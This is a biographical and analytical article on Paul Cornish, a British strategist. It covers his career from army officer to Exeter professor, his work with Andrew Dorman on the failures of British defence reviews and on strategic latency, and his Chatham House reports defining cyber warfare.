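# Paul Cornish: career and writings on British strategy and cyber security

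## From the army to Chatham House and RAND Europe

Paul Cornish (born 1959) is a British scholar of strategic studies, the field that examines how states use armed force, or the threat of it, for political ends. He has been an army officer, an arms control analyst at the Foreign Office, a professor at several universities and a research director in think tanks. He now directs a centre at the University of Exeter that works to improve public understanding of defence. British national strategy and cyber security are recurring subjects in his later writing. National strategy is how a government matches its security aims to the resources and methods it has across all its departments. Cyber security is the management of all risks in or from digital networks, from carelessness and crime to attacks by states. He is not the Paul Cornish, also born in 1959, who is a curator at the Imperial War Museum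 and writes about firearms for Osprey Publishing.

Most of what is on record about Cornish's career comes from short online biographies by employers, publishers and professional networks. The fullest is *Professor Paul Cornish*, from the University of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), which brings academics and government officials together. Tel Aviv University's *Prof. Paul Cornish* shares whole sentences with it, so both probably derive from one text, and where they agree they are little more reliable than a single source. The University of Exeter added several dates in a press release of 3 August 2023, *Leading international security and defence policy expert appointed to lead Policy@Exeter*.

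### Education, the army and the Foreign Office

Cornish earned a degree in modern history at the University of St Andrews and a master's in international relations at the London School of Economics (LSE). He then trained as a British Army officer at the Royal Military Academy Sandhurst and served in the Royal Tank Regiment for six years in the 1980s.

After the army, he took a doctorate at Cambridge. His thesis, *A token commitment* (1993), grew into the book *British Military Planning for the Defence of Germany 1945–50* (1996), published in Palgrave Macmillan's series Studies in Military and Strategic History. It covers the years up to the outbreak of the Korean War, when British troops were occupying part of Germany and the chiefs of the armed services had to decide what they would do if the Soviet Union attacked westwards. According to the publisher's summary, as reproduced by the bookseller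 Hive, the chiefs believed that strategic air power with atomic weapons would be highly effective and that the Middle East should take priority in British planning. Neither belief gave them much reason to keep an army in Germany. They made token gestures to keep up French morale but consistently refused a real "continental commitment", the traditional British term for a promise to fight on the European mainland with a substantial force.

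Cornish's first research subject was a government with too few forces to meet its obligations. It ranked the dangers it faced, accepted the risk where it ranked the danger lower, and let an ally expect more help than it meant to send. Much of his later writing on British strategy returns to this problem.

He also spent two years as an analyst in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office. The University of Exeter's *Our team* identifies his unit as the Arms Control and Disarmament Research Unit. CSaP and Tel Aviv University place the two years after he completed his doctorate, but *Paul Cornish*, from Hachette UK, the publishing group behind one of his later books, places them before.

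Hachette UK's account fits the dates better. If Cornish had spent two years at the Foreign Office after his 1993 thesis, he could not have joined his next employer, Chatham House, before 1995. But CSaP places him there in the early 1990s and credits him with some ten years there in all, about six of them in his second spell. That leaves around four years for the first spell, which would have had to start in about 1993, because he had left and held another post before he began teaching at Cambridge in 1998. "Some ten years" is too loose a figure to settle the matter, but he most likely worked at the Foreign Office while he finished the thesis.

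### Chatham House, Cambridge and King's College London

Chatham House, or the Royal Institute of International Affairs, is a London think tank founded in 1920. It publishes the journal *International Affairs* and gave its name to the Chatham House Rule, which lets people at a meeting use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Cornish's first post there was Senior Research Fellow.

In May 1996 Cornish published *Europe and the challenge of proliferation* with Peter van Ham and Joachim Krause. It dealt with his Foreign Office subject, the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to states that do not yet have them. The paper belongs to the Chaillot Papers, a series of policy studies that the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), an EU agency, now runs. In *Paul Cornish*, the institute describes it as a study of the main proliferation challenges facing Europe as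 a whole and of the policies that the chief West European countries and their security organisations had formed in response. The book on Germany appeared the same year, so by 1996 Cornish was publishing on both the history of British planning and current European policy.

He next became Lecturer in Defence Studies at what is now the UK Defence Academy, where King's College London provides the academic teaching for serving officers. Powerbase's *Paul Cornish*, a wiki entry and a weak source on its own, places him at the Joint Services Command and Staff College, which trains army, navy and air force officers together, and puts this post between Chatham House and Cambridge. That order fits the dates in the other biographies. From 1998 to 2002 he was Lecturer in International Security at Cambridge.

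Cornish then directed the Centre for Defence Studies, part of the War Studies group at King's College London. As On Think Tanks' *Centre for Defence Studies* explains, the centre carries out its own research on defence and security, commissions outside research, and organises working groups, conferences and seminars for academics and policy specialists. It also sells analysis and consultancy to defence and security clients and teaches short courses for practitioners, according to King's College London's *Centre for Defence Studies*. The director of such a centre answers to officials and paying clients as well as to other scholars, as Cornish also did in most of his later posts.

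None of the biographies dates the directorship, and CSaP gives its length only as "several years". Cornish left Cambridge in 2002 and was back at Chatham House in 2005, and King's College London's *Peter Neumann* lists Neumann, a specialist in terrorism, as the centre's director from 2005 to 2007. Cornish must therefore have held the post at some time between 2002 and 2005, assuming it did not overlap with his Cambridge lectureship. He may have held it for less than the full three years, because Powerbase mentions him lecturing at King's in the same period.

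During this period he edited *The Conflict in Iraq, 2003*, a collection on the American-led invasion, in which Britain took part. Palgrave Macmillan published it in October 2004. Its chapters cover the build-up to the war, the fighting, and the political and economic consequences for the countries involved. Several contributors were colleagues at King's, including Wyn Bowen, Michael Clarke and Andrew Dorman. Dorman later became Cornish's most important co-author on British strategy.

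Cornish returned to Chatham House in 2005 and was Carrington Professor of International Security and head of the International Security Programme until 2011. Tel Aviv University calls him the "inaugural" holder of the chair. Chatham House (2026) lists the programme as part of its Global Governance and Security Centre, which opened in 2025. According to The Alphen Group's *Paul Cornish*, he founded the institute's cyber security research project while he led the programme. His reports on cyber warfare came out of that work.

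In 2009 Cornish joined the Strategic Advisory Panel of the Chief of the Defence Staff, the professional head of the British armed forces. In March that year he and Dorman published an article in *International Affairs* subtitled "From Strategic Defence Review to Strategic Decay in Less than a Decade". The British International Studies Association (BISA 2025) lists it among Dorman's works. Cornish therefore became an adviser to the head of the armed forces within months of publicly criticising the state of British strategy. His membership of the panel shows that senior officers wanted to hear from him, but the biographies contain nothing about how far they acted on his advice.

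### Bath, Exeter and RAND Europe

Cornish was Professor of International Security at the University of Bath, but no biography gives the dates. Biographies tend to list Bath just before Exeter, where he was working by 2013. Powerbase's entry, which is based on Chatham House pages from 2009, doesn't mention a post at Bath. He probably took the post straight after Chatham House, in 2011 or 2012, and held it for two years at most.

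At Exeter, Cornish was Professor of Strategic Studies and helped to build up the Strategy and Security Institute, which does research, teaching and consultancy on security and strategy. The university has given three different accounts of the institute's founding. In a 2023 press release, it said Cornish co-founded the institute in 2013. When it appointed a later director, Anthony King, it credited General Sir Paul Newton with setting the institute up in 2011. In its report of a lecture by General Sir Patrick Sanders, it gave the year as 2010.

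Newton has the better claim to be the founder. An institution announcing a new appointment in a press release has reason to be generous to the person appointed, and 2013 is the latest of the three dates. There is stronger evidence for Cornish's part in the teaching. War on the Rocks' *Daniel Steed*, a contributor's note on an American defence website, says Steed joined the "newly established" institute as a lecturer to help design a master's degree under the direction of Newton and Cornish. The note dates from the time, its writer had no reason to flatter Cornish, and it agrees with the university's later description of him as co-designer of the degree.

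Cornish left his Exeter professorship in December 2014 and returned to the university in 2023. This is why Tel Aviv University gives the 2014 end date, while CSaP describes him as a current Exeter professor, with a title he received only on his return.

Cornish was Research Group Director for Defence, Security and Infrastructure at RAND Europe from 2015 to 2016, according to CSaP, the only source that dates the post. RAND Europe is the European arm of the RAND Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation that began in the 1940s by advising the US Air Force. RAND Europe has its main office in Cambridge and does commissioned research for governments, public bodies and other clients. If those dates are right, he held the post only briefly, and it was the last permanent full-time job that the biographies record before 2023.

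### Visiting, advisory and commercial roles

Cornish began taking part-time appointments before he left Exeter, and they made up most of his work between RAND Europe and his return. Tel Aviv University calls him an "independent analyst and author" in this period. He also wrote for general readers in *2020: World of War* (2017), a book of scenarios of future conflict. The table lists the roles for which some date or description survives.

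| Years | Role | Body |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–18 | Associate director or co-director | Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, University of Oxford |
| From 2013 | Participant | UK–China "Track 1.5" talks on cyber security |
| 2015–17 | Principal Research Associate in computer science | University College London |
| 2017 | Professorial Fellow in Cyber Security | National Security College, Australian National University |
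| About 2018 | Director of his own consultancy | Coracle Analysis Ltd |
| About 2018 | Chief Strategist, leading on national strategy and international cyber security | Cityforum Public Policy Analysis Ltd |
| From 2019 | Visiting Professor | LSE IDEAS, the LSE's foreign policy think tank |
| From 2021 | Non-resident faculty member | Blavatnik Interdisciplinary Cyber Research Centre, Tel Aviv University |
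| Undated | Associate fellow | Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank |
| Undated | Non-executive director | Padlock, a firm matching businesses with cyber security consultants |

Most of these roles concern cyber security, but few are technical. The post at University College London was in a computer science department, but Cornish trained in history and international relations, and his contribution was on policy. The talks with China, for example, were what diplomats call "Track 1.5" meetings, in which officials informally meet academics and other outsiders so that each side can try out positions without committing its government. In September 2018 he also designed and directed a conference on military operations in cyberspace at Wilton Park, the Foreign Office's conference centre in Sussex.

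The Oxford centre studies how countries build up their capacity for cyber security. Cornish helped to lead it from its first year, but biographies differ on his title. CSaP and The Alphen Group, a network of defence specialists to which he belongs, both list him as associate director from 2013 to 2018. The University of Exeter calls him a "founding co-director" in 2013, and Tel Aviv University uses co-director in the heading of its entry and associate director in the text. Every biography that gives a full span of years uses "associate director", so that is the safer title for the whole period, though he may well have been one of several co-directors at the start.

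Sources disagree on when Cornish's *Oxford Handbook of Cyber Security* appeared. Tel Aviv University gives 2018, The Alphen Group expected it in 2019, and the University of Exeter, writing after publication, gives 2021. The earlier dates look like forecasts that were never corrected. The date of his visiting chair at LSE IDEAS is better supported, because Lindley-French (2019) congratulated him in *Chair's Note, 10 June 2019* on having just received it.

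### The return to Exeter

Cornish returned to the University of Exeter in August 2023 to run Policy@Exeter, which Claire Dunlop had founded in 2020 to connect the university's researchers with policy-makers. Two months later the university opened the Centre for the Public Understanding of Defence and Security (CPUDS) as part of Policy@Exeter, with Cornish as director. According to the University of Exeter's *Centre for the Public Understanding of Defence and Security*, the centre's purpose is to promote "intelligent, informed public debate" about defence and security. Cornish was still directing both bodies in May 2025, when the university held a reception to celebrate the centre.

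The biographical note to a June 2026 essay describes Cornish as Professor of Strategic Studies at Exeter and director of CPUDS. It does not mention Policy@Exeter, which suggests that he had given up his post there, although no announcement confirms this. In 2023 he was a member of Sandhurst's Academic Advisory Board and was advising a company called Henderson Risks. CSaP now lists him as the board's chair and as Head of Global Risks at Henderson Risks.

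In *Putting the British Army Back on its Feet* (2026), Cornish asks whether an army of about 74,000 regular soldiers, 4,000 Gurkhas and 26,000 volunteer reservists can do what the government has promised. The promises come from the Strategic Defence Review of 2025, the government's most recent full review of defence policy. They include a minimum of 100,000 full-time and reserve troops, a wide range of new vehicles and equipment, and a corps headquarters for NATO with two British divisions under its command, all by about 2035.

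Cornish argues that "no less can be spent" on defence. He does not argue that Britain should spend more, a claim he says governments have found easy to ignore for decades. He reasons that the Prime Minister and the Defence Secretary have endorsed the plan, which makes it the government's own, and that no cheaper version exists. Anyone who proposes to buy fewer armoured vehicles, or to put off buying artillery ammunition for five years, is therefore proposing a different plan that nobody has worked out. Cornish directs much of this argument at the Treasury. In his view, its proper business is the level and timing of funding, but its ministers and officials too often believe they can also judge the size and shape of the forces that the money should produce.

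The argument is neat, but it depends heavily on the first step. A government can endorse a plan in a published review and leave the funding for later, as British governments have often done. A Treasury official could fairly reply that a plan without a budget is only an aspiration. Cornish allows for that reply by accepting that ministers may revise the plan if they will not fund it. He asks that they then also reconsider where and how heavily Britain commits itself, and be honest about it with the public and with allies. The allies matter to him because they take British declarations at face value. When a prime minister calls defence the "first duty" of government, other European governments suppose that he means it. The French were in much the same position in the late 1940s, when the British chiefs of staff offered them gestures instead of troops.

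## Risk and choice in British national strategy

In 2009, Cornish and Andrew Dorman began a series of articles in *International Affairs* on the gap between what British governments promise and what they pay for. They asked why successive governments reviewed their defence policy and soon had to start again. By 2015 they had moved from criticising failing administration to proposing a way to prepare for dangers that nobody can foresee.

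### Why defence reviews fail

In *Blair's wars and Brown's budgets* (2009), Cornish and Dorman argued that the government's system for analysing defence and making hard choices about it was deteriorating, perhaps beyond repair. In *National defence in the age of austerity*, published that July, they applied the argument to the recession, when the Ministry of Defence would have to cut its plans and tighten its management.

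In *Breaking the mould* (2010), Cornish and Dorman argued that defence policy repeats a cycle of four phases. In the first, failure, the government denies that it needs a new review, although it has missed the goals of the last one. In the second, inertia, ministers admit the need but are slow to begin, and lobbies use the delay to campaign. In the third, formulation, officials write a policy based on hopeful assumptions about budgets and savings. In the fourth, misimplementation, new military operations or resistance inside the ministry push the policy off course, and the next failure begins. Cornish and Dorman later called this a "Groundhog Day" cycle.

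Cornish was the sole author of Chatham House's *Strategy in Austerity*, published in October 2010, just before the new Conservative-Liberal Democrat coalition released its Strategic Defence and Security Review (SDSR). He wrote that such reviews usually fail because the budget falls too far short of the strategy or because planners do not foresee new challenges. He wanted the Ministry of Defence to think less about inputs, such as weapons and equipment, and more about outputs, the things its forces must be able to do. In the press release, preserved by Wired-Gov as *Is the SDSR at risk of failure?* (2010), he added that the government had allowed at most six months for the review, which left little time for ideas.

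That exercise was the Strategic Defence and Security Review (SDSR), the government's review of defence and security policy, which was repeated in 2015. The coalition published it with a National Security Strategy. Both used a risk-based approach, in which planners rank dangers by likelihood and harm, prepare for some and knowingly accept the rest. In *Dr Fox and the Philosopher's Stone*, Cornish and Dorman (2011) praised the approach but thought the review was failing faster than any before it. They thought the coalition had a very clear strategy, economic recovery, and disagreed that the British had forgotten how to make strategy.

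Cornish and Dorman published two more articles before the 2015 review. *Smart muddling through* (2012) described Britain's habit of keeping some of every kind of force as both a hedge and a deliberate refusal to decide. The habit is old. According to the Council on Geostrategy's *Why Britain's strategists need to wake up*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz observed in the 1960s that British foreign policy-makers preferred common sense to abstract reasoning. *Fifty shades of purple?* (2013) proposed a "risk-sharing approach" to the 2015 review. "Purple" is forces' slang for anything shared by the navy, army and air force.

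### The case for risk

Cornish and Dorman (2015) set out their views most fully in *Complex security and strategic latency*, published in March, two months before a general election. They argued that a review should start from politics and keep asking "What is it all for?" It should not start from the budget, because money limits a strategy but cannot supply one, or from military capabilities, because a list of ships and regiments does not explain why a country needs them.

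They did not mean by this a long debate about Britain's place in the world, or a search for a "grand strategy", a single design for all of a country's power, which they called illusory. They argued that Britain faced no threat to its existence in 2015, so the size of the defence budget was a political choice, and that no likely budget would cover every danger. A government therefore has to choose which dangers to prepare for and which to risk. It can guess, or it can use a method that it can repeat and correct, and they saw no serious alternative to risk as that method. They compared risk to a gearing mechanism between a budget that was probably shrinking, forces that could adapt only slowly, and threats that could appear at short notice. An honest account of risk connects the three by showing which dangers the forces can meet.

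They conceded that the approach has two weaknesses. The first is that people judge risk analysis as though it were prediction. If planners put the chance of a war at one in ten and the war breaks out, the public will conclude that they got it wrong, even though the estimate may have been sound. The second is that everyone weighs risks in daily life and so feels qualified to dispute the government's assessment, and a published ranking of dangers gives critics specific judgements to challenge.

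After the government's 2010 review, Britain fought in Libya in 2011, Russia annexed Crimea and became involved in eastern Ukraine, the Islamic State took territory in Syria and Iraq, and Ebola spread through West Africa. Critics could point out that the government had anticipated none of these events, but Cornish and Dorman were more interested in the assumptions that the events undermined. The Ministry of Defence seemed to have counted on a quiet period after Afghanistan in which to rebuild the armed forces, and Russia had shown that some powerful European states still used violence for political ends.

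*Defence Review shows no signs of strategic thinking*, a comment from the IEA, a free-market think tank, lists the top tier of risks in 2010 as terrorism, cyber attack, international military crises, and major accidents or natural hazards. Libya and Ukraine were both international military crises, so the planners had identified the right kind of danger but not the place or date, which no ranking of risks can be expected to predict. However, the category was so broad that it could hardly have been wrong, and it was little help in choosing between a patrol aircraft and a tank regiment. The IEA complained that the government's purchases did not follow from its list, because ministers had put terrorism, cyber attack and natural hazards at the top but planned for an aircraft carrier, destroyers and submarines.

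Scotland is a more damaging case. The government knew well in advance that Scots would vote on independence in 2014, and that a vote to leave would profoundly change Britain's strategic position. Even so, the ministry apparently allowed no contingency planning. Cornish and Dorman blame the way politicians applied the approach, not the approach itself. That seems too generous, because if ministers leave out the risks that embarrass them, the ranking will be least reliable where the political stakes are highest. Cornish and Dorman also mentioned a possible referendum on membership of the European Union, little more than a year before Britain voted to leave.

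### The missing patrol aircraft

Maritime patrol aircraft search for ships and submarines from the air. The outgoing Labour government had already withdrawn the RAF's old Nimrod MR2s when the coalition scrapped their replacement, the Nimrod MRA4, in 2010. Ministers knew this would leave a gap and accepted it.

Tension with Russia rose during 2014, and more foreign submarines began to operate in or near British waters. This raised concern that the submarines carrying Britain's Trident nuclear missiles might be vulnerable as they left and entered harbour. As a short-term remedy, the ministry asked NATO allies for help. Cornish and Dorman expected the next review to decide whether to fill the gap, possibly with American aircraft. In November 2015 the government announced that it would buy nine Boeing P-8 Poseidons to fill it, and the first arrived in Scotland in February 2020.

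Critics of the 2010 review had complained that it gave too little indication of when an accepted risk would stop being tolerable, and the Nimrod decision shows why that matters. The danger returned within four years, but the first replacement aircraft arrived more than nine years after the cancellation. A defender of the decision could say that the approach worked, because ministers took the risk knowingly, saved money, and borrowed from allies when the danger grew. But Britain could borrow only because its allies had kept the kind of aircraft that it had given up.

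### The dispute over "hybrid warfare"

Russia's conduct in Ukraine also drew attention to terms that Cornish distrusted, including "hybrid warfare". Frank Hoffman, an American defence writer, defined it in 2009 as an adversary's simultaneous use of conventional weapons, irregular tactics, terrorism and crime in the same battle space, for political ends. In *Strategy in Austerity* Cornish allowed that the idea might offer some insights but called it lazy, "a hedging posture masquerading as a new paradigm". Cornish and Dorman asked in 2015 when warfare had ever not been hybrid. They thought British defence circles were too fond of such labels, "asymmetric" and "ambiguous" among them, and treated a word or two as both an explanation of the threat and a response to it. A planner cannot use such a label to rank risks, because it does not specify what might happen, how likely it is or what harm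 it would do.

A witness before a House of Commons committee took almost the opposite view, arguing that anyone who uses only the vocabulary of the Second World War or the Cold War will struggle to explain the problem to policy-makers and the public. The witness considered hybrid warfare a real "paradigm shift" and pointed out that Russian thinkers treat conflict as one spectrum, from information to nuclear weapons. Monaghan (2019), an analyst at the Ministry of Defence, defended the concept less strongly, and Cornish could accept most of his position. Monaghan called "so-called hybrid warfare" merely the latest attempt of its kind by states and groups that want to overturn the existing order, but he still thought that governments had to respond to it.

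The two sides are also partly talking about different things. According to MCDC (2019), a multinational defence research programme, the concept entered American, British and NATO strategy documents as a description of how armed conflict was becoming more complex. General usage has since changed. The LSE's *The Russian threat to European security* (2026) uses "hybrid activities" to mean a Russian campaign, beyond the purely military threat, to weaken European states' will to resist. Cornish's 2010 objection does not rule out such a campaign. But his criticism still has some merit, because a term whose meaning shifts so easily is a poor guide to which forces a country should buy.

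### Ten rules of defence reviews

Cornish and Dorman found further obstacles in the way governments conduct reviews. The historian Lord Hennessy, who gave evidence to the inquiry behind the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Towards the Next Defence and Security Review* (2014), had suggested that unwritten laws might govern such reviews. Cornish and Dorman took up his idea and listed ten laws, which fall into four groups.

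| What the rules explain | The rules | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Why reviews do not last | Events overtake them; governments do not keep to their own logic | The Falklands war followed the 1981 review by a year. Britain went on building up its air and civil defences after a 1952 paper had judged defence against thermonuclear weapons impossible |
| Why money runs short | Governments underfund reviews; they claim to have brought rising costs under control | In 1998 the goals, the forces and the budget did not match. "Smart procurement" soon gave way to "smart acquisition" |
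| Why ministers have few choices left | Recent purchases tie their hands; some subjects are off limits | A second aircraft carrier needs a crew and more aircraft. Ministers hesitate to cut Scottish regiments or the Gurkhas |
| Why reviews turn into lobbying | Service chiefs turn on one another; factions within each service do the same; allies apply pressure; the media campaign | In 1981 the air force and the army protected themselves, and the navy took most of the cuts |

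The rules on money and on earlier commitments reinforce each other. When ministers make a pledge before a review, such as not to cut the regular army, they protect one part of the budget, and any savings have to come from the rest. Contracts with private firms alone committed the ministry to between £1.4 billion and £1.8 billion a year for a decade. Planners might therefore have very little money to move, however well they ranked the risks.

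These laws are loose. Several of the examples come from the 1981 review, which is an exception to the rule about controlling costs, and events probably overtake every review in some way. The 2015 review is a better test, because Cornish and Dorman wrote before it took place. They thought further reductions in the forces likely. Dorman, in *The New 'Ten Year Rule' and the Defence 'Commentariat'*, recalls that the ministry was contemplating cuts of 20 to 40 per cent six months before the review was published, until David Cameron made one of the most dramatic U-turns in recent British defence policy. According to Defence-in-Depth's *SDSR 15* (2015), the forces received an extra £12 billion of equipment, and the government committed to NATO's target of spending 2 per cent of national income on defence. The risk-based approach survived too, since HM Government's *National Security Strategy and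 Strategic Defence and Security Review 2015* (2015) has a risk assessment as an annex.

A contributor to War on the Rocks thought the review "isn't half bad" and closed at least some of the gap between Britain's commitments and its forces. Dorman (2016), in *The UK Defence Review recognises the immediate risks*, was less impressed and argued that the review's promises rested on flawed assumptions. His caution was justified. By 2020 the ministry's equipment plan was £13 billion short, and most of the extra money that Boris Johnson's government then found for defence went towards the shortfall. Dorman and Cornish had been wrong to expect cuts, but their rule about underfunding held.

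### Strategic latency

Cornish and Dorman feared that all these pressures were shortening the outlook of the risk-based approach to five years, the length of a parliament and of the review cycle. As planners look less far ahead, ministers want immediate value for money from defence spending, which shortens the outlook further.

Their remedy was strategic latency, a term more often used in discussions of technology. In their closing pages they define it as a way for defence planners to think beyond the short term, anticipate plausible futures, and avoid tying the long-range plan for military capabilities too closely to a five-year picture of risk. In practice this means keeping a balanced mix of armed forces even when the current ranking of risks does not seem to justify it. Under the risk-based approach, planners ask what might challenge the country soon. With latency, they also ask "what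 capabilities might be needed in the longer term?"

Cornish and Dorman contrasted latency with "liquid strategy", a phrase they adapted from the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, who described a modern world in which institutions break down before they can take a settled form. A liquid strategy would shift easily from one threat to the next. They thought this far-fetched, because no government can redirect procurement, recruitment and training overnight. With latency, a government accepts that its forces change slowly, so it maintains variety in advance.

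Latency also differs from spare capacity, because it concerns the range of things the forces can do, while spare capacity only provides more of what they already have. Spare capacity is still useful, and the ministry drew on it to send personnel to Sierra Leone during the Ebola epidemic. In Iraq and Afghanistan, however, British gunners had little practice in counter-battery fire, which means finding and hitting the enemy's guns. By 2015 the army had a generation of artillery officers who might lack skills that their predecessors had, and spare guns would not have solved that problem.

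The Nimrod affair is the best argument for the idea, because an aircraft that takes a decade to replace should not depend on a five-year ranking of risks. But the proposal takes up barely a page, and Cornish and Dorman do not explain how much of each capability is enough or what to give up when money runs out. Each service could cite latency to defend whatever it already owns, which is the lobbying that the ten rules describe. Cornish and Dorman had themselves called the balanced force a deliberate refusal to decide in 2012.

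Scholars of organisations have since offered another explanation for that force. They accept the four-phase cycle but trace much of it to the ministry's own interests. Like other large bureaucracies, they argue, it protects its budget and freedom of action, and tends to make small changes and present them as large ones. A balanced force suits it because commanders can then decide for themselves how to meet each new threat. These scholars do not think the result foolish, because an organisation that adapts slowly can insure itself through variety, much as an investor does by holding different assets. Their view on this is close to that of Cornish and Dorman.

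Other critics object to basing strategy on risk management. They argue that it leads a government to plan its response to events, whereas a grand strategy would aim to shape events in the country's favour, and that the two approaches produce quite different reviews. Cornish and Dorman cite Julian Lindley-French among those who want a review to begin by defining the country's desired end-state. Cornish and Dorman suspect that the services would then draw up their requirements and leave the Treasury to pay. That concern about money is reasonable, but it does not answer the criticism that risk management is passive. Their own question, "What is it all for?", seems to require a government to decide what it wants to achieve in the world, and it cannot do that by ranking dangers.

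### The review of 2025

Before the election, Cornish and Roberts predicted in *UK defence review 2025* that the next Labour government's review would offer no fresh direction, partly because the officials who had drafted the previous two reviews would also draft this one. They thought only events, such as an American ultimatum on European defence spending, might force a change. They also attacked the belief that technology could replace military mass, meaning numbers of ships, battalions and aircraft, arguing that it could only multiply the effect of mass.

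By 2026 Cornish had a higher opinion of the result, at least for the army. The Strategic Defence Review of 2025 gives the forces three roles: to protect the United Kingdom and its territories, to deter and defend in the Euro-Atlantic area, and to shape global security. These roles partly answer the question "What is it all for?" The second also gives a central place to deterrence, which means preventing an attack by persuading the attackers that it would fail or do them more harm than good. In 2015 Cornish and Dorman had hoped that latency would bring conventional deterrence back into the British debate.

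The army plans to move to a mix of 20 per cent crewed platforms, 40 per cent reusable ones such as drones, and 40 per cent consumables such as munitions. Cornish approves, because new technology would multiply the effect of a smaller mass without replacing it. He finds "an element of latency" in the plans for vehicles and equipment, and considers the whole as "liquid" as anyone might hope, although in 2015 he and Dorman had doubted that strategy could be liquid at all. He also clarifies the earlier proposal by distinguishing risks that planners can calculate from futures that are plausible but not yet calculable. Ranking works for the calculable risks, but a government needs forces varied enough to adapt to the rest.

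The army's plan runs to about 2035, well beyond one five-year review cycle. Cornish expects procurement delays and setbacks in the public finances during that time. If the rule about underfunding holds again, ministers will look for things to postpone. Artillery ammunition, his example of a false saving, is part of the 40 per cent of the mix that an army uses up and has to replace.

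## Cyber warfare as a political problem

In March 2009, Cornish published a Chatham House report on cyber security and his first article with Dorman on the failings of British defence policy. A second report, on cyber warfare, followed in November 2010. The first report is mainly about how a country should organise itself against many kinds of attacker. The second argues that attacks in cyberspace are hard to manage largely because no political limits apply to them and because politicians have left the subject to soldiers and engineers.

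### Four kinds of threat

In *Cyberspace and the National Security of the United Kingdom* (2009), Cornish, Rex Hughes and David Livingstone distinguished four kinds of threat: state-sponsored attacks, ideological and political extremism, serious and organised crime, and lower-level crime by individuals, such as hacking for amusement. Hughes specialised in internet governance, and Livingstone was a consultant and former naval officer. Their report opened a project that Chatham House ran with Detica, a company that analysed data for intelligence and security agencies.

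The four kinds overlap, and Cornish and colleagues warned against ranking them from trivial to grave. Imam Samudra, one of the men behind the 2002 Bali bombings, reportedly urged young Muslims in a prison memoir to break into American computers and commit credit card fraud to fund their struggle. A bank defrauded in this way cannot easily tell whether the culprit is a thief or a terrorist.

They therefore advised the government to focus less on who an attacker was than on what any attacker could do. They proposed a "national cybersecurity regime", a set of shared principles and habits that would link departments, companies and private users without a central authority giving orders. As a start, officials could add shading to the National Risk Register, a government chart that plots the likelihood of each danger against its impact, to show how far each danger and the response to it depended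 on computer networks. An influenza pandemic would get a medium shade on both counts, because it would keep some technicians at home while network traffic rose. Attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies, would be among the first priorities.

Criminals and terrorists depend on networks too. Police and intelligence agencies could study an adversary's operation as a consultant studies a business, find where it relied on computers and disrupt it at those points. This might make cyberspace too difficult for such groups to use, or at least push them back into the physical world, where they would move more slowly and leave more traces.

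The proposal is weakest on who should be responsible. Cornish and colleagues rejected the idea of a lead agency with a central plan, which they thought would be too slow, but ended by asking which department should make policy. They also insisted that cyber security was not exclusively a military problem, yet compared society's position to trench warfare against a faster enemy. They wanted technical specialists to have a more central role in making policy, a view that Cornish and Livingstone had largely reversed by the following year.

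### What counts as cyber warfare

*On Cyber Warfare* (Cornish, Livingstone and colleagues, 2010) concentrated on the most serious end of the range. The other two authors, Dave Clemente and Claire Yorke, worked in Cornish's programme at Chatham House. Northrop Grumman, an American arms manufacturer, sponsored the project, and the four authors thanked Mike Steinmetz in particular for contributing at every stage. A company that sells defence technology gains when governments take cyber warfare seriously. The conclusions do not obviously favour the sponsor, since they include warnings about alarmism and about leaving the problem to the armed forces and industry. But the sponsorship may have made it less likely that anyone would ask whether "warfare" was the right subject.

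The four found the term "cyber war" exaggerated, "although not ridiculously so". They considered "state-sponsored cyberattacks", the phrase from the 2009 report, too narrow because groups and individuals could also take part. They chose "cyber warfare" to cover warlike actions that may or may not amount to war, but admitted that it is hard to separate warfare from war logically. They wrote that if some of the activities had little to do with war, there was a case for another term, perhaps "cyber power".

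Their definition took shape as a reply to a "strawman", a deliberately crude account of cyber warfare as conflict between states that use precise force, can identify and deter one another, and know when they have won. Cornish and colleagues replaced it point by point:

| Subject | The crude definition | The proposed definition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | States | States, and possibly others "in various ways" |
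| Force | Precise and proportionate | Extremely difficult to direct precisely |
| Targets | Military and industrial | Also civilian, or a server room that many clients share |
| Weapons | Mainly military | Almost always code and hardware with other uses |
| Attackers | Identifiable and deterrable | Nearly impossible to identify, and so to deter |
| Advantage | With the defender | With the attacker |
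| Outcome | Recognisable victory or defeat | Neither is easy to recognise |

The second column of definitions is more realistic, but it describes typical features of cyber warfare without giving a test for whether a particular event qualifies. A gang that steals from a bank through someone else's server has most of these features, yet Cornish and colleagues did not regard theft, or espionage on its own, as cyber warfare.

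They had come close to a test earlier in the report, when they suggested that an attacker who intends to do serious harm to a state or its citizens, or to disable its infrastructure, is closer to committing an act of war than one who wants money. They also wrote that actual warfare would require both sides to recognise unambiguously that a state of war exists. The final definition includes neither condition.

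The difference matters in the two best-known cases of the time. In spring 2007, during a dispute over a Russian war memorial in Estonia, attackers flooded the websites of Estonian banks, media and government departments with so much traffic that they stopped working. Many people blamed Russia, which denied involvement, and the Estonian authorities eventually prosecuted a lone hacker. The case fits the proposed definition well because the attackers were uncertain, the targets were civilian and there was no clear victor. But it fails the test of mutual recognition, and the test of intent is hard to apply when nobody knows who gave the orders, if anyone did. Cornish and colleagues judged that it was neither espionage nor traditional warfare, because nobody was trying to make Estonia surrender its sovereignty.

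Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, attacked industrial control systems in Iran's nuclear programme. It used several previously unreported software flaws, and Cornish and colleagues reasoned that the intelligence-gathering behind it pointed to a state. The worm was plainly intended to disable infrastructure, but it fits the definition less neatly than the Estonian attacks do. It spread to thousands of other computers, as the definition would suggest, but its makers had directed its force rather precisely. Later analysis showed that its destructive part looked for the particular equipment that ran the centrifuges at Natanz and left most other machines unharmed. The mutual recognition test would also exclude Stuxnet, since neither side declared that it was at war. The test may have disappeared because a report on cyber warfare would have had very little to discuss without these two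 cases.

### Bringing politics into cyberspace

Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian soldier who wrote *On War*, held that war continues politics by other means. A political purpose starts a war, directs it and limits how far it goes, and soldiers serve that purpose. Cornish and colleagues agreed that politics should govern war in this way, but argued that cyberspace had broken the relationship. They called cyberspace *terra nullius*, land that belongs to nobody, and said that technology had created a shared space faster than people had agreed on how to behave in it.

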